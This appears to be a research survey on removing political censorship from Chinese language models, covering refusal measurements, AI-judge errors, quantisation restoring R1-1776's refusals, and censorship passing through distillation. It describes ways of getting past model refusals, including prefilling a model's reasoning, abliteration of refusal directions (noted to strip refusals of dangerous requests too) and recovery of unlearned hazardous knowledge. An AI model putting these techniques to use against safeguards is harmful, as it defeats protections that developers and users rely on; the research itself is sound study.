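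Colville's opening sentence presupposed that such instructions existed, so the model might have invented a plausible list. His comparison with other countries is better evidence. When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model wrote that its answer should be neutral and objective. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) presents the test as evidence that the models promote pro-Beijing views as well as refusing to discuss certain subjects. If a developer chose training prompts from a list of censored topics, the list might not include a question about China's reputation, and the decensored variant could keep the original model's answer.

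### Fewer refusals without an attempt to decensor

Refusals may decline even when nobody is trying to remove censorship. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put the same 300 political questions in Chinese to 17 Chinese models, four of Meta's Llama models and four models that Japanese companies had built by retraining Qwen for the Japanese market. The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time, the Japanese derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%.

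Ito and Takaguchi conclude that some of the Japanese companies' derivatives retained Chinese political correctness. If the companies had advertised their models as decensored, the difference between 40.7% and 11.7% would have looked like a success. The result supports using a placebo, a copy retrained on unrelated material, to test how much of a variant's change comes from its political training.

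This comparison is looser than one between an original and its variant. The Chinese group includes models from four developers, while all the derivatives descend from Qwen, so the original Qwen models may have had a refusal rate below 40.7%. Ito and Takaguchi also detected refusals and reservations by searching for set phrases, such as "As an AI language model", in answers of at most 100 tokens, so these rates do not measure state narratives. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers comply with regulations. The test set omits some of the most heavily censored subjects, as it does not mention Tiananmen Square or name any Chinese leader.

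China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* tests Qwen, Kimi K2 and a system called NurAI separately for "hard" and "soft" propaganda. According to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*, *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance. This fits the Japanese results, although developers who want a useful product may put less effort into political answers than the makers of a decensored variant do.

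### How reliable the automated judges are

Most of these measurements rely on a language model to classify the answers, and language models can badly misjudge political answers. In Frank's experiment on removing directions, a human reviewer and several AI judges classified the same 96 answers. The human considered 16% of them evasive in a way that followed the party's position, compared with 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% for Gemini.

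Gemini labelled 43 answers as evasive, and the human agreed on only 14 of them. The human considered about half of the other 29 partly factual and about a fifth fully accurate, while most of the rest were generic filler. Gemini missed only one of the 15 answers that the human called evasive, but it often mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones.

This kind of error can make an improvement look smaller than it is. In this test, Gemini flagged 93% of evasive answers and 36% of the others. If decensoring reduced the true share of evasive answers from 50% to 10%, a judge with these rates would flag about 65% of answers before and 42% after, a fall of 23 points instead of 40. The distortion could be larger if the decensored model gave many partly factual answers, which Gemini misjudged most often.

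Judges can also miss bias. Nous Research reports propaganda in only 1% of Arete-27B's answers, so its judge evidently does not over-report political evasion as Gemini tends to. But a judge with a narrow definition of propaganda might miss an answer that is slanted only by what it leaves out. Arete's factual accuracy score of 2.98 out of 5 suggests that many of its answers had other problems.

Automated scores are more useful for ranking models than for measuring exactly how slanted they are. Human reviewers who coded Chinese answers from four of Frank's models found the most propaganda in Qwen2.5-7B, followed by a distilled DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4. Gemini's narrative scores ranked them in the same order, at 4.33, 3.54, 1.83 and 1.08. The reviewers read 32 answers per model, but these evidently came from only 16 questions, each asked once normally and once with an unrelated direction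 removed. They did not code any answers from Qwen3 or Qwen3.5, so nobody has checked the maximum score of 5.00 against human judgement.

Human reviewers also disagree about some of these categories. Frank measured agreement between two human reviewers of the Chinese answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 1.0 for refusal and 0.79 for propaganda but only 0.40 for evasion, so some of the disagreement between humans and AI judges may come from a vague definition of evasion. Agreement also varied by subject. The AI judges almost always agreed about Tiananmen Square but often disagreed about the Uyghurs.

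A reasonable compromise is to have a model classify all the answers and people check a sample. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge, and a human annotator reviewed some of its ratings. In a comparison of a decensored model with its original, the sample should include answers from both, and the annotators should not know which model wrote each answer. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the judge makes different errors on the two models.

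### Restored facts or another viewpoint

The evidence could mean that retraining restores facts the original model had learned to withhold, or that it instills a different viewpoint, much as the developer's training instilled the earlier one.

Nous has made statements that support both readings. It described Qwen's bias as shallow, which fits the first, but Cybernews also quotes the company as saying that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". If values are that easy to change, a decensored model's new values may also be shallow.

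There is fairly strong evidence that the original models already contained some of the facts. Ko's abliterated copy of Qwen affirmed that the army fired on civilians in 1989, although nobody had trained it on new answers. Once researchers had got around R1's censorship, both judges rated its answers more accurate than R1-1776's. R1 therefore probably contained most of the relevant facts before Perplexity trained it to make R1-1776.

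R1-1776 may still answer differently from an uncensored R1. Its answers were further from o3-mini-high's, and it added false details about Qin Yongmin that made him seem a more prominent dissident. Both results could come from a new viewpoint or from careless training examples. Its Chinese answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang also stayed the same, which fits poorly with the idea that retraining removed a single layer of censorship and exposed facts already in the model.

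MAI-DS-R1 is limited evidence that decensoring restores facts, because some of the facts or framing in its training answers may have come from models other than R1. On its Azure platform, Microsoft describes the answers as R1's own, but Hassan and colleagues write that the company produced them with R1 and "internal models".

Decensoring could change a model's viewpoint on some questions and only make it answer more often on others. The original model can have learned the answer to a factual question, such as whether soldiers fired on protesters, without stating it. But it may have no suppressed answer to a question of political judgement, such as whether Taiwan should be independent. In that case, any clear position the decensored version takes must come from somewhere else.

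Current tests mostly use questions for which the accurate answer embarrasses the Chinese government, so a model that had learned to criticise China indiscriminately would do well on them. NewsGuard's ten false claims, for example, all favour China. Researchers could better distinguish accuracy from hostility by adding false claims that are hostile to China and true ones that favour it.

| Test | If retraining restored facts | If retraining installed another viewpoint |
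|---|---|---|
| False claims hostile to the Chinese government | The variant rejects them as often as the original | The variant accepts more of them |
| True claims favourable to the government | The variant still affirms them | The variant denies or qualifies more of them |
| Political questions about other countries | Answers stay about the same | Answers move towards the teacher's |
| Remaining factual errors | They resemble the original's | They resemble the teacher's |

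The test on other countries would be especially useful for R1 and its variants. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant deviation in R1's answers on US politics, so retraining had no obvious bias to correct there. If a variant's answers on US politics changed and a placebo's did not, the political training would have affected more than censorship.

A variant's errors are better evidence of where its account came from than its accurate answers are. Two models can both correctly state that the army fired on protesters without one having learned it from the other, but they are unlikely to produce the same false detail independently. If R1-1776's mistakes about dissidents also appeared in another model's answers but never in R1's, that model would be a good candidate for Perplexity's undisclosed teacher.

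Researchers could summarise the direction of the errors with a simple balance:

B = (errors favouring the government − errors against it) / all errors with a clear direction

Suppose an original model made 18 errors in the government's favour and 2 against it, while its decensored variant made 2 in the government's favour and 8 against it. B would fall from 0.8 to −0.6. The variant would be more accurate, with half as many errors, but most of them would be against the government. A variant that had only recovered suppressed facts should have a B closer to zero.

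Naseh and colleagues already have answers from R1 and R1-1776 to the same 10,030 prompts. Human reviewers could mark the direction of each error in a sample of these answers without running either model again. A comparison in Chinese, where R1-1776 seems to have changed least, would need new answers.

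## Whether the censorship remains in the weights after removal

A decensored model may still contain the mechanism that made the original censor. Retraining could erase that mechanism, or leave it in place and add something that usually outweighs it. The two outcomes look alike in ordinary use, but they could differ after changes such as further training or a reduction in numerical precision.

DeepSeek's own training left facts in DeepSeek-R1 that the model no longer stated. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, asked R1 what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests, and it replied that it was not sure how to approach the question. When they started its reasoning with the words "I know this" and let it continue, R1 described the demands of the students and workers, the declaration of martial law and casualties estimated in the thousands. A tendency to refuse might survive Perplexity's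 retraining in the same way.

### Finding refused topics without a list

Prefilling means writing the opening words of a model's output. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a crawler that uses prefilling to find refused topics without a prepared list. The crawler starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and repeats three steps.

1. It asks about a topic it already has and prefills the reasoning with a sentence such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes:". The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten items.
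2. It discards items that are too similar in meaning to topics it has already found.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new topic, then submits them without prefilling. If the model refuses at least half, the topic joins the list and can start another round.

The last step is essential because the model might invent topics to complete the list.

Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an American model whose published training data include 36 kinds of request that it should refuse. The crawler found 30 of them (31 according to the paper's abstract), while asking the model what it refuses found 28. The crawler's advantage was much clearer with DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's output. Direct questions did not reveal the model's political restrictions, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights,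 the Chinese political system, the Covid-19 pandemic and censorship itself, among other subjects. Llama 3.3 refused none of these, so the refusals evidently came from DeepSeek's training.

As Rager and colleagues acknowledge, the crawler finds only topics that a model can name, and it looks for refusals, so it would miss most state narratives.

DeepSeek-R1-70B skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals, much like the smaller models that Cyberey and Evans tested. But when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipped reasoning therefore seems to be mostly a sign of the censorship rather than its cause, which makes it useful for recognising the same behaviour in a variant.

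### R1-1776 at full and reduced precision

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values, so it takes up fewer bits and the model needs less memory.

Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on the 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit version refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described pro-democracy demonstrations. The 8-bit version gave no reasoning and apologised for being unable to answer.

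The empty reasoning and the wording of the apology both match DeepSeek-R1-70B, so rounding probably brought back the original's behaviour. General damage would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. The researchers also ran Llama 3.3 at 8 bits, and it still answered questions on these topics, so rounding alone does not create political refusals in this family of models.

How the model was made is slightly unclear. Perplexity calls *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* a distilled version of R1-1776 in its model card, which could mean that the company trained Llama afresh on R1-1776's answers. Rager and colleagues describe it as a retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B. The returning refusals fit their description better, because a Llama model trained only on R1-1776's answers would have had few such refusals in its training data.

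Perplexity reports in the same card that retraining reduced the score on its "China Censorship" test from 80.53 to 0.2. An engineer at the company confirmed to the researchers that it had evaluated the full-precision model during development but used the quantised one in its service for developers, which showed similar censorship. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025 but does not appear to have publicly explained the cause or the repair. If it only switched the service to full precision, anyone who quantised the published weights could still bring the censorship back. The model's download page lists 18 quantised versions.

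The China Media Project tested Perplexity's free version before this fix, so quantisation might have contributed to the pro-government answers it found in Chinese. But quantisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The quantised 70B model refused in both languages, so quantisation would not explain why the answers differed between them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on MAI-DS-R1, ReAligned-Qwen3.5 or Arete-27B, so the evidence that quantisation can restore political censorship comes from a single variant.

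### How rounding could restore a refusal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a simple formula for rounding a weight w:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here Δ is the rounding step, N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight is 1.28, the step is 1.28/128 = 0.01 at 8 bits and 1.28/8 = 0.16 at 4 bits.

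Suppose retraining raises a weight by 0.001, from 0.032 to 0.033. If 8-bit storage rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, both values become 0.03 and the change disappears. But a rise from 0.0345 to 0.0355 crosses a rounding boundary, so the rounded value changes from 0.03 to 0.04. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about one in ten rounded values (0.001/0.01) will change by 0.01 and the rest will stay the same.

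Rounding the weights preserves the average change made by retraining. If retraining shifts each weight by 0.001 and rounding uses steps of 0.01, a tenth of the weights jump a full step, so the average change is still 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Rounding also adds noise, an error of up to 0.005 in either direction on each weight. The typical error is 0.01/√12, or about 0.003, which is three times the change made by retraining. *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on making models forget misinformation, concludes that an altered model becomes indistinguishable from its original when enough weights round to the same values, but this leaves out the weights that jump.

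Whether this noise matters depends on how the changes to the weights combine. Suppose a row has 4,096 weights and every entry of the input is 1. If retraining raised every weight by 0.001, the output would rise by about 4.1. The rounding errors would partly cancel, for a typical total of 0.003 × √4,096, or about 0.2, which is much smaller than the effect of retraining. But if the changes from retraining also partly cancelled, leaving only 5% of the 4.1, their effect would be no larger than the noise. At 4 bits, the noise would be 16 times as large, or about 3.

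Abliteration makes many small changes to the weights that work together. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and weights of about 0.03, removing a typical refusal direction changes each weight by about 0.03/√4,096, or 0.0005. If the weights were then rounded in steps of 0.01, about 19 in 20 would match the original's rounded weights. The matrix's output along the refusal direction would still fall to about a tenth of its original size, and what remained would be random. An abliterated variant should therefore usually keep its new behaviour at 8 bits.

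Experiments on unlearning show that rounding a model's weights can restore behaviour that training had suppressed. Zhang and colleagues examined models trained to forget particular texts while keeping their other abilities. At full precision, these models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after rounding to 4 bits. One model's score for reproducing Harry Potter novels word for word was 13.0 at full precision, 12.4 at 8 bits and 75.6 at 4 bits. Unlearning that made larger changes to selected parts of the network survived 4-bit rounding much better, though the models usually lost some knowledge they were supposed to keep.

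R1-1776, however, changed at 8 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models behaved much the same at 8 bits as at full precision. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same difference between 8 and 4 bits in Llama 2 7B. Ordinary models also tend to be stable at 8 bits. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 8-bit rounding never significantly changed how often a model refused harmless prompts, and the largest shift was 3.6 percentage points. At 4 bits, one small Qwen model's refusal rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2. If rounding noise caused the reversal in R1-1776, that model must have been unusually sensitive to it.

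Quantizing a decensored model, which rounds its weights, could bring the censorship back if the model only narrowly favors not refusing. The forum post *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* speculates that retraining produced a brittle mechanism for not refusing. In DeepSeek's distilled models, the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning section largely determines whether the model reasons at all. Suppose R1-1776 starts to reason with a probability of 0.6, and rounding shifts the log-odds by 1 against it. The probability falls to 0.36, whereas the same shift would reduce a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar effect in models fine-tuned on private information, where rounding changed almost no tokens at positions where the model had been nearly certain. One 4-bit method also preserved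 the fine-tuning change almost intact on average, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

A reply to the forum post points out that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantising might partly return a variant to its original state. This could matter for the full-size R1-1776, but it is a poor explanation for the 70B model, which started from Llama's weights.

Researchers could test the narrow-margin explanation by measuring the probability of that first token in the full-precision model. They could also reverse the rounding error, comparing the 8-bit model, V + e, with V − e, where V is R1-1776's weights and e is the rounding error. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that reversing the error in other chat models also reversed its effect on their behaviour. If only V + e censors, the particular error is responsible. If both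 do, many changes to the weights of that size would probably bring the censorship back, which would be stronger evidence that retraining had only just outweighed the censorship.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Nous Research describes the bias it removed from Qwen as "applied late" and "applied thin", according to Cybernews. "Late" might refer to a late stage of training or to the model's last layers. "Thin" could mean that removing the bias takes few training tokens, that few layers hold it, or that it returns with little retraining.

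There is good evidence that removal takes little training, at least on the makers' own tests. *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* reports that Nous made only two passes over its 52.8 million tokens. *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA* reports that the score on questions about the purge of Zhao Ziyang rose from 0.20 to 0.80 after training on just 492 pairs of answers, half in English and half in Chinese. But the result can vary with language, as it did for R1-1776. When the maker added the same adapter to a merged model, the score rose from 0.40 to 1.00 on a neutral English prompt about Tiananmen Square, but from 0.00 to only 0.40 on a neutral Chinese prompt about 4 June.

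Censorship can be removed with little compute, but this is weak evidence that it has been erased from the weights. Training can change what a model writes just by making another answer somewhat more likely than the censored one. Abliteration uses no training tokens, and it removes refusals of dangerous requests with just as little compute, so this kind of shallowness is not specific to Chinese politics.

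The evidence that only a few layers hold the censorship is mixed. Frank traced political refusals in Qwen3-8B to a trigger in one layer, but attention heads in several later layers amplified the signal. The small amount of training Nous needed is not evidence either way, because even brief fine-tuning can change every layer.

Multiverse Computing makes a stronger claim about where the censorship is located. In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), it says it "identified and removed the specific weights responsible" for the restrictions while keeping refusals of harmful requests. If it set those weights to zero, they would stay zero after rounding with the formula above, so a return of the censorship at 8 bits would suggest that other weights had also helped produce it. If the models stayed uncensored, that would only weakly support the claim, because most models behave much the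 same at 8 bits.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a politically decensored model becomes censored again after a little retraining, which would be the closest test of whether the censorship was erased. Refusals returned in the 8-bit version of R1-1776 without any retraining, which suggests that some censorship may have remained in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's steering experiment also suggests that removal can be incomplete, since it recovered much of the hazardous knowledge that another model had supposedly unlearned. Neither result shows how Arete-27B would behave.

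### Measuring how fast a variant relearns

Researchers could train a decensored variant and a model that never had the censorship on the same small set of refusals. If the mechanism is still in the variant, it should need fewer examples to start censoring again. A simple measure of the head start is

S = 1 − n_variant / n_control

where each n is the number of examples a model needs before it refuses half of a separate set of political questions. If the variant needs 20 and the control 200, S is 0.9. If they need equal numbers, S is 0.

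Llama 3.3 70B would be a convenient control for the 70B R1-1776, which descends from it, because it refused none of the Chinese topics. But it lacks training on R1's reasoning, so it might learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to censorship. A better control would be a copy of Llama trained on R1's reasoning about mathematics and code, then on the same uncensored political answers as R1-1776. Zhang and colleagues used a similar baseline for unlearning, a model trained without the texts that the others had to forget. Perplexity has not published its political examples, so outsiders would have to decensor DeepSeek-R1-70B themselves to match the two models exactly.

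The choice of relearning examples matters just as much, because any model can be trained to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Training both models to refuse only those questions, then running the crawler to see what else they refuse, would reveal more. Falun Gong and the fallen politician Bo Xilai were on the list that the 8-bit R1-1776 produced. If the variant starts refusing questions about them after 20 examples and the control does not, the variant probably kept more of DeepSeek's censorship than its ordinary answers showed. The training examples should include full reasoning and use unfamiliar wording for the refusals, so that the original's behaviour is easier to recognise. If the variant then skips its reasoning or uses DeepSeek's standard apology, it cannot have copied that from the examples.

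Researchers should test state narratives separately, because a variant might relearn refusals faster than narratives. They could train both models on the Chinese government's account of Taiwan and check whether the models' answers about Xinjiang change too. They should repeat each run several times and at several learning rates, since which model learns faster may depend on the rate.

### Whether the original's political direction still works

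The three 70B models are also well suited to testing the original's political direction. Llama 3.3 is the model before DeepSeek's training, DeepSeek-R1-70B is the censored version, R1-1776 is the decensored version, and all three share a coordinate system. Each model is about 141 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far smaller than the full-size R1.

Researchers would compute a direction in DeepSeek-R1-70B that separates censored answers from factual ones on the same subjects. They would then measure how strongly political questions activate that direction in R1-1776, and test whether adding it makes R1-1776 censor again.

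| Activation in R1-1776 | Effect of adding the direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still strong | The original's refusals return | The mechanism remains, but something outweighs it |
| Still strong | Little change | The model still computes the signal, but later layers no longer turn it into refusals |
| Weak | The original's refusals return | Retraining weakened the trigger and left the response in place |
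| Weak | Little change | The mechanism is gone or now uses another direction |

Adding the direction to Llama 3.3 at the same strength would be a control. If Llama also began to refuse, the direction might produce refusals in any related model, whether or not DeepSeek had trained it to censor.

Repeating the measurements on the 8-bit R1-1776 could help explain why its refusals returned. If political questions activated the direction weakly at 16 bits but strongly at 8 bits, rounding would have restored the trigger. If the activation was equally strong at both precisions, the trigger was probably already present at 16 bits, and rounding weakened whatever had kept it from causing a refusal.

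## Whether the narratives come from pretraining or post-training

If a developer taught a model the Chinese government's account during post-training, undoing that training should bring back whatever the base model had learned before. But if the base model had already learned the government's account from its pretraining text, even a perfect removal would leave it in place. In terms of weights,

W(original) = W(base) + ΔW(post-training)

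and reversing part of the second term does nothing to the first. This could explain why Leonard Lin's abliterated Qwen2 still called the Uyghur camps a lie after it stopped refusing. It also affects how to interpret retrained variants. Where the base model favours the government's account, a variant that gives a different one probably owes it to the outsiders' training examples.

However, a base model has no single account to return to. It should give a different version of June 1989 when continuing a government press release than when continuing a foreign history book. Post-training can make one version the default without adding any facts.

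### Plain text and chat format

The pseudonymous researcher who found three censorship directions in Qwen3.5-9B also tested its base model. The base model answered accurately when it completed plain text, but shifted towards the official line when the question was in chat format, with the markers that separate a user's message from an assistant's reply.

The researcher extracted directions from both the base and the post-trained model and found that their cosine similarity was about 0.93 in the first layer and about 0.5 in the layers where the decision is made. Measured by squared length, about 86% of one direction lies along the other in the first case and 25% in the second. The first layer mostly reflects the words of the prompt, so close agreement there is unsurprising. Unrelated directions would have a similarity near zero, so the 0.5 suggests that post-training heavily reworked something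 the base model already had.

The shift in chat format may not show that pretraining taught the model to censor, because a model labelled "base" may have had other training too. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) also reports considerable censorship in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Conmy doubts that this is a pure base model, because it calls itself Qwen much more often than other base models identify as their makers' assistants. He suspects mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers often add selected material. If Alibaba included assistant conversations at that stage, chat format could trigger behaviour learned from them. Web pages that quote chatbots could have a similar effect. Putting the same question to the base model as an interview with a historian would show whether it shifts in any dialogue or only when it writes as an AI assistant.

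Post-trained models also become more truthful outside chat format. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, which all scored below 30% for honesty under normal use. Their scores rose considerably when they simply continued a text or were first shown a few example answers. The weights were the same throughout, so these models must have learned more than the government's account. That account seems tied mainly to the assistant role, although the opening of a text can also favour one account over another.

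### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven small models, four of them Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote 79 short disputes between two countries, in which one might shoot down the other's military aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. Its preference for China was

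ln(P(China) / P(other country))

averaged over both orders of the names. Suppose a model favours China by 2 and whichever country is labelled A by 1. It scores 3 when China is A and 1 when China is B, so the average is 2 and the preference for the letter cancels out. Bladon and Bent also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and based their main results on 31 scenarios in which the models' preferences usually reversed, as a real preference should.

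| Chinese model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

A score of +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Only Qwen ended with a clear preference for China, and its base version was close to neutral. The three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. In all, six of the seven models shifted in the direction one might expect from their developer's home country, but with only seven models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some assistant training.

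Qwen's preference extended to invented countries. It favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Qwen cannot have learned this from news reports about either country, so the preference is broader than a memorised account of particular events.

These results are only indirectly relevant to state narratives. Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and a model could side with China in a border dispute but still describe the events of 1989 accurately. They also acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. The size of Qwen's preference also depended on the format, falling to +0.84 when the model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5's base and chat versions is more relevant, because the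 two versions' activations differed most on Chinese political topics.

The same experiment gives weak evidence that pretraining matters. When the questions were in Chinese, the answers of all seven base models shifted towards China, by an average of 0.32. These included American models, which no Chinese company had post-trained. The shift was small, and it may partly come from the translations, which Claude wrote in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

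### State-scripted text in training data

Chinese state media could produce such a shift. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six studies. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set built from web pages, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles.

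About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this material.

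The training data of American commercial models probably also contains state media text. In tests from 2023 and 2024, Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Messing, a co-author, has since found substantially higher rates in newer models.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They trained separate copies on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects and on random Chinese web pages, then gave each copy standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the starting model's, where 50% would mean no difference.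 The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the starting model answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on the same number of web pages still called it autocratic. The slant remained after post-training, so ordinary assistant training does not necessarily remove what a model learned about China earlier. However, the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and the model had seen little other Chinese text. The same articles would probably have less effect if they were scattered among trillions of tokens.

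The paper's evidence on commercial models comes from asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have trained their models to praise the Chinese government in Chinese, so the training text is a more plausible cause.

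Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, the models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, and that Chinese text may be more favourable to China even without state involvement. An answer can also be more favourable than its English counterpart and still be accurate, so 75.3% is not the share of answers that repeated a state narrative.

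Chinese developers' pretraining text may be more one-sided than CulturaX. Ito and Takaguchi describe requirements from February 2024 under which developers must reject any source with more than 5% "illegal or harmful" content and leave out information that China blocks, including Wikipedia. If a developer followed these rules strictly, the model might never learn some of the facts, and abliteration could not reveal them. The accurate answers from Qwen's base model and Ko's abliterated copy show that these models still learned many of the facts.

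### What models inherit from a Chinese teacher

Many companies use Chinese models without trying to decensor them. Some build on the weights and so inherit the original's pretraining. Others use distillation, training their own model on a Chinese model's answers. That model receives none of the Chinese model's pretraining directly, so any censorship it acquires must have come through those answers.

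In CTGT's distillation experiment of July 2026, the student model described the Uyghur camps that its DeepSeek teacher denied. Cyril Gorlla, the company's founder, describes the experiment in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the main student was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human ratings (r = 0.948).

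The measure of censorship is the difference between the two halves of each pair, which cancels out a model's general caution about famines or massacres. On the main political pairs, the teacher's average gap was 45.45 points. Distillation changed no student's gap by more than one point.

Gorlla wrote that the company had expected this result, although Semafor's report suggested otherwise. In earlier research on "subliminal learning", student models picked up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, mainly when both had started from the same weights. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did not start from the same weights. CTGT's training material covered only finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. It was also small, and a critic in the forum thread quoted CTGT's article on the research as listing 220 training prompts and 176 examples for one stage of training.

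CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, so it benefits if customers worry less about distillation. Semafor reports that none of the models CTGT sells use Chinese models. The company has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, which makes the result easier to check. It plans to test a student model from a Chinese model family next.

Conmy obtained almost the opposite result. Conmy trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to about 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four that a classifier flagged as sensitive with regard to China. Qwen denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. Llama denied about 35% after training, up from about 1% before.

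| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B, already post-trained | Llama 3.2 3B, base version |
| Training material | Finance problems | About 20,000 general prompts |
| Sensitive Chinese content | None | Four prompts, removed |
| Result | Gap within one point of the student's before distillation | Denied about 35% of facts, up from about 1% |

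The student's starting point may explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS already had a settled way of answering political questions, and a few hundred finance problems may not have been enough to change it. The Llama base model had to learn how to be an assistant, and Qwen's answers were its only examples.

The rise from 1% to 35% may overstate how much censorship passed to the student, because an untrained base model often doesn't answer questions and so has fewer chances to deny anything. A model with only 3 billion parameters also makes many mistakes. To test the teacher's influence more directly, Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the training material. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained on Qwen's answers to these prompts, but only about 5%, close to the honest baselines, when trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3.

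It is unclear how the denials spread through answers about other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content, which the China filter would miss, may be responsible. Alternatively, Llama may have learned in pretraining how Chinese officials or chatbots discuss these subjects, and training on Qwen's answers may have made it more likely to adopt that role. In either case, Conmy's result supports Nous Research's suspicion that Nemotron, the American model Nous Research rejected as a teacher, had absorbed Chinese values from other models' output. Anyone making a retrained variant should check the teacher for state narratives, even if the training examples never mention China.

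### What remains when companies build on Qwen

Refusals and reservations can remain when a company builds on a Chinese model's weights. The four Japanese derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi tested averaged 11.7% for refusals and reservations, but two scored 0%, one 11% and one 35.7%. The nine original Qwen models in the test averaged about 54%, so the decline is larger when the derivatives are compared with those models than with all Chinese models.

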